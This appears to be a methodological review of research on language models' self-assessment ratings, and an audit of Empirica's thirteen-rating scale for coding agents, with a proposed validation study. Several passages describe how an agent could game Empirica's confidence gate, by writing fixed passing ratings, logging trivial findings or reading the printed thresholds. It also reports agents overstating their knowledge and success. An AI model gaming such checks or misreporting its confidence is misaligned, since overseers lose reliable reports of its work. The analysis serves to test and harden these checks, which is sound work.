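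The paper's main argument that effort is specific to the model is that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. Effort's correlation with model size was −0.45 on standard tasks and −0.25 on hard ones, compared with 0.25 and −0.08 for confidence. If effort ratings only reflected the difficulty of the task, they shouldn't depend on which model gave them.

However, the study had only twelve models, and a correlation near zero across twelve cases has a standard error of about 0.30. The researchers report that all their size correlations are significant at the 0.001 level, including the −0.08. That would take roughly 1,700 independent cases, so they must have counted many ratings from each model as independent. Self-esteem ratings also fell with size, even more strongly than effort ratings did (−0.54 and −0.47). Finding tasks easier would not obviously lower a model's self-esteem,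 so some other difference between large and small models, such as their post-training, may be shifting several ratings at once.

Swapping ratings between models would be a better test. If Claude's effort ratings predict Claude's failures better than Llama's ratings of the same questions do, and Llama's ratings better predict Llama's failures, the ratings contain information specific to each model. To test whether that information is about effort, an experimenter could vary how much reasoning one model does on a fixed question and see whether its effort ratings change.

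### Signals inside the model

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for separate states in a model's internal activity instead of its replies. Their design was much like the three changes above. For each of six dimensions, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each pair asking the same question with different framing. For self-assessed capability, one prompt told the model that it was a mathematical expert and the other that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. The other pairs varied the stakes, the effort requested, the audience, whether someone would score the answer, and whether the task called for precision or open exploration.

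Probes then identified which framing a model had read, with an average accuracy of 63% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 100% for the versions with 30 and 235 billion. The probes' six directions were nearly perpendicular, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence of six independent internal states.

The probes may simply have detected the wording. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the effort probe was fully accurate after the first of 48 layers, as a word detector would be. Li and colleagues tested the probes on new factual questions, but kept the same framing phrases in front of them. The near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variation in how the framings changed the models' average activity,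 so the framings had a large effect in common.

The researchers also tried steering, which means adding one of these directions to a model's activity while it runs. Steering for capability raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Steering for effort raised another's from 81% to 88% and made its replies 28% shorter. These percentages match 4, 7, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 16, the number of questions in a related steering test. If this test also used 16 questions, the first model gained three correct answers and the second gained one.

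Bakman and colleagues looked for internal signals with a more practical aim, to catch errors when a model answers from a supplied document. They used a small set of labelled examples to find directions for three qualities:

- context reliance, or using the document instead of memory
- context comprehension, or extracting the relevant information
- honesty, or not giving an answer that the model has reason to think is wrong

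The method measures the model's activity along each of the three directions and combines the results into one uncertainty score. It beat other methods trained on the same amount of labelled data by up to 13 points on a measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the combined score is useful, but weaker evidence that the three signals are distinct, since they could all be noisy measurements of the same quality.

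### From an internal signal to a spoken rating

A genuine internal signal may not influence what the model says about itself, because a probe trained by an experimenter can find information that the model doesn't use. In the larger Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested, probes could distinguish almost perfectly between prompts asking for an explanation suited to a researcher and prompts asking for one suited to a small child, but steering along the probe's direction alone barely changed the replies. Kumaran's experiment on whether a model stands by its answer gives better evidence that a rating and a decision share a cause, but it covers only one signal in one model.

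A model's expressed uncertainty can also differ from an independent measure of its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question several times and counting how many of the new replies didn't contradict the statement. They did this for 13 models on 11 datasets and calculated the average confidence behind each hedging phrase, such as "I think".

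They then used those averages to predict confidence on new questions. The typical error for GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one. The error rose for all 13 models, so the same phrase corresponded to different levels of confidence on different kinds of task. Numbers may be more consistent than phrases, but if a know rating varied like this, a fixed threshold of 0.70 would mean different things on different tasks.

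To test whether a know rating depends on an internal signal, an experimenter would hold the task and answer fixed, strengthen the signal by steering, and collect the know, uncertainty and context ratings. If the know rating depends on the signal, it should be the only one that rises. Steering might just make the model favour high numbers, so the experimenter would give some copies a reverse-keyed question, where a higher number means knowing less. Removing the signal should also stop the know rating from changing with whether the framework is popular or obscure.

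## Auditing a thirteen-rating scale for coding agents

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis or independent validation of Empirica's thirteen ratings. *We Gave AI a Mirror. Now It Measures What It Believes*, on the developer's site, calls the system "validated" on more than 1.19 million observations, 790 sessions and 210 transactions, where a transaction is one measured piece of work. Thirteen ratings at three points make 39 per transaction, so 210 transactions would produce about 8,200 ratings. The 1.19 million observations must therefore include much more than separate self-assessments, and the sample for a correlation across tasks is probably closer to 210. The site gives no correlations or success rates.

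That leaves the documentation and a few sample reports. They show how Empirica teaches agents to use the scale and reveal some problems a proper study would have to avoid.

### What the examples teach

Van Assche's April post contains four pairs of know and uncertainty ratings: 0.65 and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40, 0.82 and 0.15, and 0.90 and 0.08. The two ratings correlate at −0.96 across these pairs. This isn't evidence of how models use the scale, because the pairs are illustrations, and the last three come from successive stages of the same login job. On a job that goes well, know should rise and uncertainty should fall, even if the two are only loosely related across jobs.

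The examples matter because agents read them. Two instruction files for agents contain similar ones: Nubaeon's *empirica-framework* (Nubaeon is the account that publishes the code) and Empirica's *Epistemic Transaction Planning*. There are more in two tutorials, by Van Assche, in *Adding Epistemic Hooks to Your Workflow*, and by Van Assche, in *Your AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, and on the page for version 1.2.1 of Empirica. Each cell below gives know and then uncertainty:

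| Where the example appears | Start | Gate | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| April post | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.08 |
| *empirica-framework* | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.20 |
| *Epistemic Transaction Planning* | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.15 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| *Adding Epistemic Hooks to Your Workflow* | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.08 |
| *Your AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* | 0.50, 0.40 | | 0.85, 0.10 |
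| Version 1.2.1 page | 0.60, 0.40 | | 0.85, 0.15 |

Every pair sums to between 0.85 and 1.05. Every gate example passes the gate, and in every job knowledge is higher and doubt is lower at the end than at the start. No example shows an agent that knows the code well but is unsure what the user wants.

The version 1.2.1 example lists all thirteen ratings at the start and the end; twelve rise and uncertainty falls. Even impact, the significance of the work, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although adding a login system is no more significant once the agent has finished it. An agent that imitated this example would move all thirteen ratings together.

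An agent could anchor on these examples by copying their numbers, as some models did with the planted error counts in Yang's experiment. It could also copy the relationship between the numbers, for instance by writing 0.70 and 0.30 when neither value appears in the examples. Counting how often each number appears in the agent's ratings would detect only the first kind of anchoring.

The agent's ratings in one sample report may be copied. Van Assche presents the report as a real session, edited for clarity, in which the agent rated itself 0.82 for know, 0.15 for uncertainty and 0.75 for coherence. The first two numbers also appear in the gate example, both in the same post and in one of the instruction files, and the third appears in the post's list of sample ratings. The agent may have copied the examples, or Van Assche may have taken the examples from a session. The published material isn't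 enough to tell which.

### Whether pairs of ratings prevent gaming

Van Assche names four pairs of ratings that are supposed to keep an agent honest: know with uncertainty, clarity with signal, completion with change, and engagement with do. A high value on one rating and a contradictory value on the other should reveal that the agent isn't rating itself honestly.

The check on know and uncertainty fails if an agent simply writes 0.85 and 0.15 on every task, because those ratings never contradict each other and always pass the gate. The pairing would catch high know with high uncertainty, but the gate already blocks that combination, so the pairing does nothing more to restrain an overconfident agent. The *empirica-framework* file also prints both thresholds, so an agent that reads it knows which ratings will pass.

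Empirica's gate also flags an agent that claims a high know rating without having logged any findings or open questions, and it requires at least 30 seconds of investigation. This should stop an agent from skipping the investigation entirely, but the agent writes the log, so a trivial finding might be enough to avoid the flag. According to Empirica's site, gaming the gate makes an agent's calibration worse. That holds only where the agent doesn't control the evidence, and part of the evidence for know is the number of findings the agent logged.

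Completion and change are the best of the four pairs, because the version-control system records whether any code changed. A high completion rating with no code change can still be accurate, for example when the agent discovers that someone has already fixed the bug.

An experiment could directly test whether pairing the know and uncertainty ratings prevents gaming. Researchers would take 100 tasks, remove a file that the agent needs from each, and let the agent investigate. They would then make two copies of each conversation. In one, the agent can't edit anything until its ratings pass the thresholds, and in the other, the ratings have no consequences. If the agent gives higher know ratings and lower uncertainty ratings in the first copy, and the pairs still add up to about 1, the pairing hasn't prevented gaming.

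### What the comparison with evidence can show

After each job, Empirica compares the agent's ratings with values that it calculates from outside evidence, such as test results, code changes and logged findings. In the session that Van Assche calls real, the comparison looked like this:

| Rating | Agent's claim | Value from evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 too high |
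| uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.13 too low |
| coherence | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 too low |

If the evidence value for know is right, the error matters, since 0.49 is well below the gate's threshold of 0.70. The error isn't visible in the report's overall calibration score, which was 0.134, where 0 is perfect, and covered nine of the thirteen ratings.

However, the 0.49 is hard to interpret. The sources for this session included logged findings, a model of the codebase and measures of prose and document quality, but no test results. Even when there are test results, someone has to decide how to convert them into a rating. In another of Van Assche's examples, 42 tests pass and three fail, and he concludes that the "know" rating was "probably" about 0.75 instead of the claimed 0.90. But the pass rate was 93%, so by that measure alone the agent had slightly underrated itself.

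The sample reports aren't reliable data either. Van Assche's post on calibration includes a report, presented as real output, in which "know" is 0.23 too high, "uncertainty" is 0.25 too low and "change" is 0.40 too low. A report in his tutorial has the same score and the same gaps for "know" and "uncertainty", but the gap for "change" is only 0.20.

Better evidence would still test whether the ratings are accurate, not whether they are distinct. Suppose an agent rates "know" at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three tasks and "uncertainty" at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the ratings all match perfect evidence. The "uncertainty" rating is accurate but redundant, because it is always one minus the "know" rating. Another agent's "know" and "context" ratings might both be 0.33 too high on every task and still be distinct, because they are unrelated to each other.

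The evidence also can't establish distinctness by itself, because several ratings share sources. If Empirica gave each source equal weight, and the sources varied equally and independently, the evidence values for two ratings would correlate at

shared sources / √(sources for A × sources for B).

The *empirica-framework* file, updated in January 2026, and the calibration post assign sources differently. These are the correlations that the formula gives for four pairs:

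| Pair | *empirica-framework* | Calibration post |
|---|---|---|
| know and do | 0.67 (tests, completed goals) | 0.50 (tests) |
| change and state | 1.00 (code changes) | 0.71 (code changes) |
| clarity and density | no evidence for density | 1.00 (code complexity, readability of prose) |
| uncertainty and context | 0.71 (gate decisions) | no evidence for either |

The software's real weights will differ, but two values calculated from the same measurements can't provide independent evidence. In the last row, the "outside" evidence for uncertainty and context also comes partly from the ratings it is supposed to check, because gate decisions depend on the agent's own know and uncertainty ratings.

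Shared sources can also make the self-ratings converge. Before the next job, Empirica shows the agent the past gaps between its self-ratings and the evidence values, with advice such as to be more cautious about *know*. An agent that follows this advice will learn to match the evidence values, including any correlations that exist only because the values share sources. If *change* and *state* then move together in the logs, the feedback might be the cause.

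Since version 1.8.0, there is another overlap because the agent can write the "grounded" ratings after seeing the results of the automatic checks. Any habit that affects its first set of ratings could also affect the second, so an audit should use the raw check results instead.

Those versions also let the agent predict the probability that each check will pass, and Empirica calculates a Brier score from the results. This is more promising because the predictions have a clear meaning and can turn out wrong. But the score may reflect mostly easy predictions, since the code-style and complexity checks run after every job, while the full tests run only when the agent closes a goal.

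### A first look at existing logs

Empirica stores its ratings in a database on the user's computer, so anyone who has used it for a few months can run a quick check. They can take the ratings from a single stage, such as the gate, and add the "know" and "uncertainty" ratings for each task. If nearly all the sums are between 0.95 and 1.05, the uncertainty rating has added almost nothing in practice. The user can't tell from the log whether the cause is the examples, the feedback or how the model interprets the words.

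An analyst needs to keep ratings from the start of each job separate from those from the end, because pooling them will make any two ratings that normally rise during work correlate, even if they are unrelated across tasks. Some ratings may also be missing. The gate examples in both instruction files contain only four (know, uncertainty, context and clarity), so an agent that follows them will leave out the other nine.

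### The full study

As a useful precedent, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of success before, during and after agents attempted tasks. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than standard reviews done afterwards, though the differences weren't always significant. For the early estimates, Kaddour and colleagues let the agent read the code but not run it, so that it wouldn't anchor on its own partial solution.

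A study of Empirica's scale needs more ratings per task and more control over what the agent sees. One version would go as follows.

1. **Settle the questions.** Clarity means a clear path forward in the April post, but *empirica-framework* asks, "Do I understand what's being asked?" Its questions for know, clarity, coherence and state all ask about understanding, so they might overlap through wording alone. The researchers should choose one definition of each dimension and write two differently worded questions for it, each with a reversed version. That makes 52 questions.

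2. **Choose the work.** Use 1,000 tasks, ten from each of 100 code repositories, and pick them so that agents solve roughly half. Four agents built on models from different developers attempt every task. The researchers analyse each agent separately. That gives about 500 successes and 500 failures per agent, enough for comparing AUROCs.

3. **Remove the cues.** The instructions explain the ends of the scale in words. They contain no example ratings or thresholds, and the agent sees no earlier ratings or feedback about past gaps. The agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a benchmark that collects four kinds of self-assessment during a task, receive their own past assessments as part of their history, which is realistic but allows anchoring.

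4. **Collect the ratings in copies.** Pause each job after the investigation and again at the end. At each pause, four copies of the conversation answer thirteen questions each, one per dimension, in random order and with about half of them reversed. Between them, the four copies cover all 52 questions. A fifth copy repeats one of the sets to measure noise. This takes 40,000 short replies, in addition to the 4,000 coding jobs. The original conversation continues without seeing any of the ratings.

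5. **Vary one thing at a time.** For 64 further jobs, prepare the eight versions described earlier, which vary the framework, the request and the settings file. The agent rates each version before starting. A good result for uncertainty would support only the narrower question about what the user wants, not Empirica's original one.

6. **Test the examples.** On another 100 tasks, give some copies Empirica's own examples and others a set in which know and uncertainty add up to 1.4, such as 0.80 and 0.60. If the agent's own sums move from about 1 towards 1.4, the examples are supplying the relationship.

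7. **Fix the outcomes.** The main outcome is whether the code passes hidden tests that the agent didn't write. Secondary outcomes are how many files it opens before its first edit, whether it asks the user a question, and whether a reviewer who can't see the ratings thinks the change needs human approval. In separate copies, the agent also estimates the chance that the hidden tests will pass, using two wordings, and an outside model estimates the same chance.

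The copies in step 4 also let the analyst check for carry-over, by comparing correlations within one reply with correlations between copies.

A pilot of 100 tasks should come first, because some ratings may barely vary. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed finished data analyses and estimated how many of 100 repeats would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70, and where the data contained a real effect, their correlation with the actual rate was only 0.34. The density question in *empirica-framework* is far less precise than that one: "How information-rich is my current state?"

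The three changes in step 5 test only three of the thirteen ratings. Impact would be easy to test by describing the same code first as part of a hobby site and then as part of a hospital system. Comparing branches at different stages of progress could test completion. It is much harder to think of a change that should affect only engagement, which is a reason to doubt that rating.

### The results that would justify thirteen ratings, two or three, or one

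The researchers should register their thresholds before collecting data. These are reasonable starting points:

- Two ratings are distinct if the whole 95% interval for their heterotrait-monotrait ratio is below 0.85, using answers from different copies.
- A rating has its own cause if the matching change moves it by at least 0.10, and by at least twice as much as any other change does.
- A rating helps the gate if it raises AUROC by at least 0.03 on repositories left out of the fitting, compared with using both estimates of the chance of passing, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero.
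- A group of ratings counts as a factor only if it appears in both halves of the repositories, with a congruence of at least 0.95. *Replicability-Gated Hierarchies*, a guide to a factor analysis package, recommends letting replication decide how many factors to interpret, because analysts often extract too many.

Each result should hold in at least three of the four agents before it changes the scale for everyone.

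Keeping all thirteen ratings would require each of the 78 pairs to be distinct, and each rating to respond to its own cause and predict some outcome that the researchers had named for it. This standard is demanding, but anyone who reads the thirteen scores as separate facts already assumes that the scale meets it.

Merging the ratings into two or three scores would be justified if the ratings fell into two or three groups that replicated, with ratios above 0.85 within each group and below 0.85 between groups. Each group's score would also have to respond to its own cause or predict an outcome that the other scores don't. A single score would be enough if one factor accounted for the ratings, they all responded alike to the three changes, and none improved on the estimated chance of passing the tests.

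Results may well be more mixed than that:

| Pattern of results | Action |
|---|---|
| A rating barely varies, or follows the example numbers | Rewrite the question and test it again before judging distinctness |
| All thirteen ratings meet the full standard | Keep thirteen |
| Two or three replicated groups, each with its own cause or outcome | Report one score per group, averaging its best questions |
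| One factor, the same response to every change, and no gain in prediction | Ask only for the chance that the tests will pass |
| One factor, and a second estimate of that chance helps as much as the other ratings | Ask for the chance twice, in different words, and average the answers |
| Know and uncertainty add up to about 1 even when the request is ambiguous | Drop uncertainty, or replace it with a question about the request |
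| Ratings correlate in ordinary work but respond to different changes | Keep them separate for diagnosing problems and combine them for the gate |
| A rating is distinct but doesn't predict success, as impact might be | Leave it out of the gate and use it to decide what people review |
| Ratings separate only when the analyst leaves out the reversed questions | Treat the separation as a response habit and merge them |
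| An outside model's estimate predicts success equally well | Use whichever is cheaper, and describe it as an estimate of task difficulty |
| The agents show different patterns | Choose the scale separately for each agent, and test again after a model update |
| The interval for a ratio includes 0.85 | Collect more tasks, and don't count the two ratings as separate evidence yet |

Some of these decisions depend on how the software uses each rating. Empirica's add-on server tells an agent to ask questions when clarity is below 0.6, load project data when context is below 0.5, and investigate when uncertainty is above 0.6. Its rules for acting use only know and uncertainty, apart from a catch-all for "moderate" ratings. If clarity and context turn out to have separate causes, there is good reason to keep both because they trigger different actions, even if neither improves the gate. The other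 nine ratings have no specific rule there, so a user would lose little in that mode if the agent stopped reporting them.
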